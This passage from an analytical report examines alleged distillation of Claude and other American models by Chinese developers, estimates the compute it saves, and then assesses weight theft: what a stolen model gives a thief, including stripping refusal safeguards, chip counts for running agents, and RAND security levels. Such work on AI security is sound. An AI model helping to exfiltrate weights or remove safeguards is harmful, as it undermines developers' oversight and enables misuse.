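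2. Some charge for a leading model but pass the request to a cheaper one. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 resellers and found this to be widespread. A service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real model scored 84%.
3. They can keep and sell the transcripts. Several Chinese developers have said that this is where the real profit lies, and that cheap access is mainly a way to attract users.

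Transcripts of people using Claude to write software are ready-made training data for coding agents. The programmers have already paid for the Claude use that produced them, and have often checked the results. An excluded developer who bought these transcripts could distil Claude without opening an account with Anthropic.

Qian could not verify that resellers were systematically collecting and selling transcripts, although collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source were circulating openly. Anthropic's September report accused SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of training on transcripts bought from data vendors, and MiniMax of secretly running its own resale service. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax set it up to collect transcripts. A reseller interested only in profit might also choose these models, because customers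 in China can get Chinese models without a reseller.

If resellers often substitute cheaper models, some of the transcripts sold as Claude's came from other models, possibly Chinese ones no better than the model the buyer wants to improve. A large developer could check for this more easily than a small group.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, calls the distillation campaigns an offshoot of this wider market. Ordinary customers fund the resellers, and their requests hide the distillers'. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. SCSP cautions that using a reseller doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

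### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026, Reuters reported that training on American models' outputs had spread in China from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Companies had written software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material. Reuters based its report on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

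Reuters described three papers in some detail:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training small Qwen models on them.
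- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model for that job.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams with limited computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, keep the answer and train their own systems on it.

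The second paper is the most useful for judging the accusations, because in it researchers at an accused company describe training Qwen models on a competitor's outputs. But the models were small, and the use was specialised and on a much smaller scale than the 151 million exchanges Anthropic alleges. None of the three papers describes how a company trained its flagship model. The teacher in the Meituan paper, GPT-4o, was almost two years old by then. A model that old suits a company that wants a cheap tool for one task, but not one trying to match the frontier.

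The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. A factory that shrinks a Chinese open-weight model to run on its own machines would be following the policy, so the policy is weak evidence that Beijing directs the campaigns against Claude.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said the government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

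### A shortage of data

Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, visited most of China's leading labs in 2026, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026), published on 16 June, treats unauthorised distillation as real and attributes it to a lack of good data. American developers can buy expert-written examples from specialist companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. China has no comparable industry, and one team told Xu's group that the Chinese vendors it had tried were unreliable. Reasoning traces from an American model quickly supply the missing data.

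Xu thought this was mainly a problem for independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba's and Xiaomi's, could draw on data from the rest of the business. Xu acknowledged that these labs might distil too, but noted that Anthropic hadn't caught them.

Just over a week later, Reuters reported on Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, and the September report added Xiaomi. If Anthropic's counts are right, the heaviest user of Claude's outputs was a lab inside one of China's largest companies, which counts against Xu's division. The shortage of data could still be the explanation, because records of shopping and deliveries don't teach a model to work through a long programming task, the skill Anthropic says Alibaba wanted.

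### How far to trust the counts

The accusers have much to gain. Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. It sent the June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. Chinese models also compete with Claude, often at lower prices. None of this makes the claims false, but it gives Anthropic a reason to lean toward high counts and to publish its most striking cases.

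Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions because it has not released the underlying records. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and it matched MiniMax's activity to that company's product plans. These methods are sensible, and the claims are far more specific than OpenAI's were in 2025, but resellers make it hard to divide the traffic between companies. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an error could attribute one developer's exchanges to another. It is therefore safer to conclude that Chinese developers collectively obtained a great many outputs than to rely on the count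 for any one of them.

An exchange also doesn't prove that anyone trained on it. The totals may include failed attempts, answers passed to customers and requests that only cleaned up other data. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Z.ai in ten days in June, most of which cleaned up text that Z.ai had already collected. Counts can also understate the amount of training data, since one answer can produce several examples. The Shanghai researchers made two from each of o1's answers.

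Anthropic may sometimes have seen what the companies did with Claude's replies, because they used Claude as a programming assistant. SenseTime had Claude write the distillation software and then start and monitor the training runs. Such cases give Anthropic a much better basis for saying that training took place.

### The replies

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. Lawyers often advise companies not to comment, so we can infer little from their silence, but Anthropic's details about accounts and dates remain without a direct answer.

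The Chinese government has replied more fully. After the accusation about Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China insists its AI sector progressed independently. In September the ministry called the American security agencies' joint advisory groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise AI.

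Chinese officials were less absolute in private. Reuters reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. They made no specific commitment.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months later.

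Critics outside China also object to the word "theft". Experts quoted by Shen argue that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's position "somewhat loaded" and notes that the company was reporting on threats to its own products. American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, much of it without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

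The comparison weakens the companies' moral case, especially when they object to the copying itself. It does less to weaken their complaints about stolen payment cards and about customers' private data passing to a foreign company without the customers' knowledge. It is also irrelevant to whether the copying took place. Several of the people making the comparison defend distillation as normal practice rather than deny that Chinese developers do it.

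## How much compute distillation saves

Published estimates of how much compute distillation saves range from about twofold to more than two-thousandfold, mainly because people count different things. Fine-tuning a base model on another model's outputs takes very little compute. Building a model that can compete with the leaders takes far more, and distillation reduces only part of that.

### Which costs a copier avoids

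| Cost | Effect of having a leading model's outputs | Published size of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a base model | None, unless the developer starts from somebody else's weights | None |
| Collecting example answers and reasoning traces | Largely replaces human experts, for skills the teacher has | No general figure |
| Grading answers | Replaces most human raters | From $1–10 or more per judgement to less than a cent |
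| Experiments to find good data and methods | Fewer | No figure |
| Reinforcement learning | Cheaper tasks and grades and a better starting point, but the student still makes its own attempts | No figure for customers who see only text |
| Serving customers | Cheaper if the copy is smaller than the model it replaces | Depends on the copy's size |

Copying probably saves the most compute by reducing the number of experiments a developer has to run, though nobody has measured this saving. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects that a developer with no training pipeline for some skill can improve very quickly by collecting a leading model's examples of it. The developer doesn't have to discover by trial and error what good examples look like. It still has to work out how to mix them with its other data, and researchers have often seen a particular teacher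 model's outputs make a student model worse.

According to MiniMax's accounts, research compute other than final training runs made up about 35% of its expenses in the first nine months of 2025. Even if copying had made every experiment unnecessary, MiniMax would have saved only about a third of its spending. However, Anthropic accuses MiniMax of distillation, so the company may already have been spending less on experiments than it otherwise would have.

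### A worked estimate

The largest campaign Anthropic has reported is Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges. The following estimate shows how much training that many exchanges could support. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each exchange contains 5,000 tokens. Anthropic hasn't published an average, but the samples DeepSeek used to distil R1 were about this long.
- The developer trains on every exchange once.
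- The student uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and its developer pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. These are round figures for a large model, not Alibaba's own.
- Every token costs $25 per million, the list price for output from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 according to Finout's *Claude Opus 4.7 Pricing 2026* (2026). Those are the two models that the campaign targeted, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

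The usual rule, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives:

tokens collected: 151 million × 5,000 ≈ 7.55 × 10¹¹

fine-tuning: 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (7.55 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

pre-training: 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning on the exchanges takes about 5% as much compute as pre-training. This ratio depends only on the two token counts, because the student's size cancels out. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 1,000 H800 chips would finish the fine-tuning in about five days and the pre-training in about 100.

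The number of tokens per exchange is the weakest assumption, so the table also shows the results if it is ten times too high or too low.

| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Fine-tuning, FLOP | Share of pre-training | Cost at list price | Cost at a 70–90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.5% | $1.9 million | $0.2–0.6 million |
| 5,000 | 755 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 5% | $19 million | $1.9–5.7 million |
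| 50,000 | 7.6 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 49% | $189 million | $19–57 million |

Lambert thinks 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange is a reasonable guess for the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. Moonshot and MiniMax together would then have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. On the same guess, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion, or 10% to 24% of the pre-training data.

A developer would probably not train on that much. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times as much very reasonable. Training the assumed student on 200 billion tokens would take 1.3% of its pre-training compute. Coding agents also resend the earlier conversation with each request, so the same text appears in many exchanges, but a developer needs to train on it only once. The higher rows may therefore be better estimates of the bill, and the lower rows better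 estimates of the training compute.

Copying at this scale doesn't save much on chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the assumed pre-training run would cost about $4.8 million and the fine-tuning about $235,000. In the middle case, the outputs cost nearly four times as much as the pre-training if bought at list price, and 40% to 120% as much if bought from resellers. Buying all 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data from Claude would cost about $390 million, far more than the $5 million of chip time it might save. A leading model's text is valuable because somebody has already paid for the research and reinforcement learning that made it good.

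Buying model outputs for distillation appears to cost little compared with a developer's research budget. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. At $25 per million tokens, they would have cost $2.5 million, less than 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

The real price could be well below the list price, since customers pay only $5 per million for the tokens they send. If those made up four-fifths of the total, the middle case would cost $6.8 million before any reseller's discount. Anthropic has since cut its prices for Opus 5.5 to $4 per million tokens sent and $20 per million received. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains that resellers commonly charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, but some send requests to a weaker model or use more tokens than necessary. Constantly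 switching accounts also loses the lower rate for text that Claude has recently processed. A company buying training data could therefore pay 90% less per token and still get a poor deal. The American security agencies also describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions, which cost a flat fee and can provide far more use than the same money would buy token by token.

The estimate leaves out failed requests, writing prompts and filtering replies, the student's own reinforcement learning, and the experiments needed to make the data useful. It also excludes the compute Anthropic used to produce the replies. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so if the teacher is three times the student's size, generating the data and training on it take the same amount of compute. Claude's size isn't public, but the copier may well have obtained as much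 compute from Anthropic's chips as it needed from its own.

Whether distillation crosses a treaty's compute threshold depends heavily on the amount of data. The middle case is just above MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, but a copier could stay below it by discarding a third of the exchanges. Distilling R1 with 4 billion tokens falls far below the ceiling.

### Where a factor of 2,000 comes from

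Wani, Page and colleagues at Lenovo concluded in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart. The ordinary model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which took about 1.73 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train on 36 trillion tokens. The distilled model was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen3-8B on outputs from the May 2025 version of R1. Wani and colleagues counted 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generating those outputs and training Qwen3-8B on them.

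The distilled model depends on the Qwen3-8B base, so its developer either did the pre-training or got the base model from someone who had. Adding the missing items from the team's own figures changes the result completely.

| Compute counted for the distilled model | FLOP | Compared with ordinary Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the outputs and fine-tuning | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 2,000 times less |
| Also pre-training the base model | 1.73 × 10²⁴ | 0.05% more |
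| Also training the teacher | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 4 times more |

Even the small figure in the top row rests on two questionable assumptions that skew it in opposite directions. Wani and colleagues assumed 750 tokens per sample, whereas Epoch AI puts R1's samples at about 5,000. Wani and colleagues also calculated the compute needed to run R1 as though it used all 685 billion of its parameters for every token, but it uses only 37 billion. Correcting both gives about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a ratio of roughly 3,500. The claim is therefore about right if it describes only the last step, for a developer who already has both models.

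That last step improved the model's results a lot in mathematics but not in science. In the team's tests, the distilled model scored 86% on AIME, the mathematics exam, compared with 76% for ordinary Qwen3-8B. On GPQA's science questions, it scored 61.1%, compared with 62% for the ordinary model.

Wani and colleagues also report that the distilled model beat Qwen3-235B on AIME, 86% to 85.7%, although the larger model took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train. Their calculation uses all 235 billion of Qwen3-235B's parameters, but the model uses only 22 billion for each token. Correcting this and including the small model's own pre-training lowers the ratio to less than three, again without counting the teacher's compute.

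### Distilling from weights

The savings were smaller for the three small models that Panferov and colleagues distilled from Apertus. They calculate that competing small models took 2 to 10 times as much compute to train. The distilled models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, while ordinary small models often train on many more, such as 11 trillion for SmolLM2 and 36 trillion for Qwen3-0.6B.

Here the count includes training the base models, because the students started from scratch. But all three students shared a single run of the teacher, which took 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, almost twice the 0.8 × 10²² used to train the student with 1.5 billion parameters. A developer who wanted only that student would have to run the teacher and train the student, using 2.2 × 10²² FLOP in total. That is 2.5 times less than SmolLM2-1.7B used, a model of similar size, but 30% more than EuroLLM-1.7B, which trained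 conventionally on 4 trillion tokens. On general tests before post-training, the distilled model scored 56.7, between EuroLLM's 54.0 and SmolLM2's 58.0.

Panferov and colleagues did not train the same students on the same text without the teacher, so some of their saving may come from better data. They used the carefully selected documents from the last phase of Apertus's training. The distilled models had the teacher's weaknesses in mathematics and in following instructions. The method needs the teacher's weights, which customers of Claude don't have. It also needs a teacher whose training had already used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than eight times the total for distilling all three students.

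### A severalfold saving on broad ability

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI's essay on companies with too few chips, examines how much compute a follower saves if its model has to be good at many things. The saving depends heavily on the test. On MATH, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models distilled from R1 match or beat ordinary models with hundreds of times more pre-training compute, but on GPQA the saving is only severalfold.

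For broad ability, the essay's standard is a smaller model that keeps about 95% of a larger one's performance. R1's distilled student with 7 billion parameters, a fifth of R1's active parameters, scored 92.8% on MATH, just over 95% of R1's score. The standard is harder to meet on science questions. The same student kept only 69% of R1's GPQA score, and the 32-billion-parameter version, which has almost as many parameters as R1 has active, kept only 87%.

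DeepSeek fine-tuned these student models on text, not on R1's full probabilities as Epoch AI's essay says, so this evidence is more relevant to API customers than the essay suggests.

Two other comparisons point to a severalfold saving. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have contributed. But the token count leaves out the compute used to make Olmo 3's synthetic data. In the second comparison, OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than its ordinary ones, judging by their speed, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the minis do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge, and OpenAI could use its own weights to distil them.

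Epoch AI concludes that distillation might cut the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, and expects far larger savings for narrow skills. It rightly calls the evidence patchy. One comparison counts training tokens and the other counts parameters, and neither converts neatly into total compute. Still, this is the most useful range available for judging whether an excluded developer could keep up, because it applies to whole models. A much larger saving would also be hard to reconcile with how much the accused companies still spend on experiments.

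### The dispute over Chinese progress

American officials make the strongest claims for distillation. In the Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, a US official called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that it significantly shortens development times and lowers spending for Chinese companies. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. They gave no figure for the time or money saved, and no one can tell from scale alone how much a model improved. In the worked estimate, the same number of exchanges can involve a hundredfold difference in tokens.

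Lambert thinks the outputs could meaningfully improve post-training, but he doubts that they are a crucial factor or that anyone could easily measure their effect on the lag between Chinese and American models. His main argument is that reinforcement learning has to use the student model's own attempts, so a company needs its own chips and software no matter how many of Claude's answers it has. Chinese developers' published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning.

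He wrote in February 2026, when Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. He called their effect negligible and suspected they were the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek was 80 times higher and covered just two weeks in July, so his judgement no longer applies to DeepSeek's activity. The argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the number of exchanges, and it is consistent with the two people familiar with Chinese developers who told Reuters that distillation was only one factor.

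Epoch AI treats the question as a race between two companies, one with ten times the compute of the other. A technique helps the company with less compute catch up only if it helps that company more than its rival. It isn't obvious that new algorithms do. DeepSeek has invented several, but the leading companies can pay more for researchers, run more experiments and read what DeepSeek publishes.

Copying ideas is more promising for a follower. After Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to its results within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design and using about half the compute. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses that o1's took ten times as much. But leaders can copy followers' ideas too, and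 a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI finds distillation probably the most compelling of the explanations it considers for how poorer companies keep up, because it might reduce compute severalfold and doesn't need much data.

These positions are closer than they sound. Savings in compute multiply, so we compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. If distillation saves threefold, it covers 48% of a tenfold gap (log 3 ÷ log 10), and if it saves fivefold, it covers 70%. Distillation would be one large factor among others at threefold and the main factor at fivefold, though both savings count as "severalfold". Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which is right.

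The two sides also disagree about how the gap is changing. The official described it as narrowing, whereas Epoch AI in April saw a fairly constant lag and guessed that it reflected a fairly constant difference in compute. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had recently suggested that the gap might be widening. Even if the lag is constant, distillation could still play a large role, because the followers might have fallen further behind without it.

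### Whether copying needs advanced chips

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips. If so, successful Chinese models are not evidence that export controls have failed. Anthropic does not estimate how many chips a developer would need to do this.

The worked estimate supports only part of this argument. Collecting exchanges takes almost no chips, because the provider's machines generate the replies. In the middle case, fine-tuning on all 151 million exchanges would occupy 1,000 chips for five days. A large Chinese company could easily manage that. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024. Restricting chips would do little to stop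 Alibaba from training on the outputs it already had.

Chips matter much more for everything else the copier must do. Unless somebody else supplies the base model, the copier must train it, which takes twenty times as much compute as the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and experiments require additional compute. Anthropic also says that restricting chips limits a developer's own training, and this part of its argument is sound for a company that wants to compete with the leaders. Export controls therefore limit copying less than they limit the other training and experiments a developer needs.

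Distillation can also weaken those controls, because a company that buys replies is in effect renting an American developer's chips. Lambert points out that accessing a banned API is far easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips. Bought replies can't replace the attempts a student model makes in reinforcement learning, but Chinese developers might be able to generate some of those attempts on domestic chips. Generating them mostly means running the model, and Blablová and Rahman found that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for running models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

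### What measurement would settle it

The disclosures of 2026 don't measure distillation's share in China's AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. The most direct measure would be a ratio:

saving = compute needed without the teacher's outputs ÷ compute needed with them, for the same performance

To measure the saving, a developer would train several models of increasing size without the outputs and see which one matches the distilled model. If a model made with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude's outputs performs as well as one made with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no outputs, the saving is threefold. Both compute totals should include reinforcement learning, experiments and the generation of synthetic data, or the estimate will have the same error as the factor of 2,000. The tests would need to be private and cover many subjects because, in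 Lambert's view, Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

The comparison should also give the developer without a teacher the same budget. The $19 million that the middle case costs at list price would rent 9.4 million chip-hours, enough to repeat V3's pre-training three and a half times. That might be a better use of the money for a company that can rent chips freely, but one that can't get chips at any price would gain more from the teacher's outputs. The saving may therefore differ between an American start-up and a Chinese one.

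Anthropic has already trained a student model on Claude's outputs and reported "significant uplift". If it published the student's scores with and without training on those outputs, along with the compute used, outsiders could estimate how much compute distillation saves for at least one model. But for this, Anthropic would have to use only the text that customers can get.

Outsiders could also look for indirect signs. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up, they should be closest to the leaders in the skills the campaigns targeted, such as agentic coding, and fall behind in those skills when providers cut off access. An interruption of a few weeks wouldn't show much, since developers can keep using the data they have collected. Comparing the accused companies with other Chinese developers is less reliable, because a company that nobody has accused may have bought transcripts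 from a reseller.

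## What stolen weights would give a thief, and how likely theft is

Distillation produces a weaker model than the teacher, and the developer still has to supply a base model, chips and most of the reinforcement learning. Someone who steals the weights gets the leading model itself without paying to train it. The main doubt is whether an excluded developer could get them. As of December 2026, no state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model.

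### What comes with the file

A stolen model works as well for the thief as for its owner. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights to run it: enough chips and its architecture, which is the plan of layers that the weights fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and the architecture is also small enough for an engineer to remember.

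| | Distiller using an API | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities obtained | Some of the teacher's | All of them |
| Probabilities | At most, those of the tokens the model wrote | Those of every possible token at every step |
| Reasoning traces | Usually a summary | Complete |
| Safeguards | The owner keeps them in place | The thief can remove them |
| Models within reach | Those on sale | Any model whose file the thief can get, including unreleased ones |
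| Owner's power to end access | Can close accounts | None |

Removing the safeguards matters most to someone who wants to misuse the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs that block such requests. Google warns in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that anyone with the weights may be able to remove both.

A stolen model is also a much better teacher than an API. The thief can get the model's probability for every token a student model writes, which allows the kind of on-policy distillation that customers of closed models can't do. A developer with too few chips for the full model could use it to train a smaller one, as Panferov and colleagues did with the open model Apertus.

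The thief can also continue training the model, though this takes more memory than running it. The training program stores a proposed correction and some running averages for every weight, which commonly brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory and can be enough to change how a model behaves.

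A regime might withhold its best models from customers to prevent distillation. Theft would then be the only one of the three routes that led directly to those models.

### What the file leaves out

| Not in the file | Consequence for the thief | Help the stolen model could give |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Can run few agents and do little training | None |
| Training data | Can't repeat or improve the pre-training | Writing and cleaning some data |
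| Training code | Has to build software for large training runs | Writing much of it |
| Practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Can't easily extend the model's skills | Writing tasks and grading attempts |
| Research knowledge | Doesn't know which ideas failed, or why the design works | Suggesting ideas, which still need testing |
| The owner's next model | Falls behind when it appears | Depends on how well the stolen model does research |

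RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The experiments behind a model cost far more than these figures, since final training runs use only a small part of a leading developer's research compute. A thief avoids paying for those experiments, but the weights contain no record of them, so the thief still has to pay for the research that leads to the next model.

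Knowledge of how to train models is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on. Weights are a single enormous file that most staff who use the model never need to read. An excluded developer that wants to keep making frontier models might therefore find the knowledge easier to steal than weights, and also more useful, because it still applies after newer models have replaced a stolen one.

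This could change as models get better at AI research. Google expects models to speed up research at first only as part of larger systems that include a company's own tools and ways of working, so it thinks the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. But it also thinks that if a model could do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost, someone with unrestricted access to that model and enough computing power could quickly reach much more powerful capabilities. Apart from the chips, the thief could then use the model to replace most of what was missing from the stolen file.

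### How many chips a stolen model needs

Suppose the stolen model has a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), so the file is 1 terabyte. Closed developers don't publish their models' sizes, but this size is plausible because RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights fill terabytes. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so the whole model fits on one server with about half a terabyte left over.

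The spare memory determines how many agents the thief can run. Agents on the same server share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own memory for the text it is working with. If an agent on a long task needs 10 gigabytes, one server can run about 50.

| Agents running at once | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 14 kilowatts |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1,600 | 3,700 | 2.8 megawatts |
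| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 | 370,000 | 280 megawatts |

The table assumes each chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 and each server draws 14 kilowatts, not counting cooling. Memory per agent is the least certain figure, because it depends on the model's design and the length of the task. At 50 gigabytes per agent, every row would need five times as many servers.

A small illegal group could manage something like the first row of the table. Sixteen H100s, the limit for unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft treaty, have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. They could hold the stolen model and run about 28 agents. Limits on training runs wouldn't stop the group, because running a model involves no training.

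Twenty-eight capable agents without safeguards could do serious harm if the group wanted help with hacking or with a weapon. They would be of little use for developing a better frontier model, which takes many experiments as well as many agents. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final training runs, enough to rent roughly 260,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each.

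Only a state or a very large company would have enough computing power for research on that scale. Running the million agents in the last row would take almost a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and their experiments would require more. But about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024 alone, so a rival state could run many thousands of agents and still have chips left for experiments. Stealing the weights would also free the chips it would otherwise have used to train a comparable model.

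### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at frontier AI companies, about how a developer could protect its weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and ability, and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level should withstand attackers of the matching class and all weaker ones.

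| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones attacking at random |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Famous hacker groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
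| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Operations that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 times a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its greatest effort |

No level guarantees complete protection. RAND defines the first four by what a system can "likely" withstand, and the fifth more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks at that level. The precautions increase steeply from one level to the next. RAND's model system has two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

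In 2024, RAND judged level 5, the top security level, to be unachievable. It thought that ready-made products and standard methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that reaching level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the precautions at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state making its greatest effort. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few tens of people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's upper levels are therefore a reasoned judgement on a disputed subject, and much of the evidence is secret.

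### What the companies say about their own level

Anthropic introduced a stronger security standard, known as ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard, which includes measures to keep outsiders from getting the weights.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, summarises that report's appendix on weight security, which describes the limits of this standard. Anthropic designed the protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure against these. This scope puts ASL-3 close to RAND's level 3, but with less protection against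 insiders.

The appendix lists ten precautions, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the network. The speed limit helps because the weights are such a large file. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer, but at a hundredth of that speed it takes more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the precautions but removed those caveats from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

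The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's revised safety policy names RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the industry, including protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. Anthropic has also said that some countermeasures it once envisaged, such as making its models highly robust against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company alone.

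Google's framework, published in April 2026, recommends a security level for each kind of dangerous ability:

| Ability of the model | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with cyberattacks, or with manipulating people on a large scale | 2+ |
| Has sped up AI progress substantially | 3 |
| Can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | 4 |

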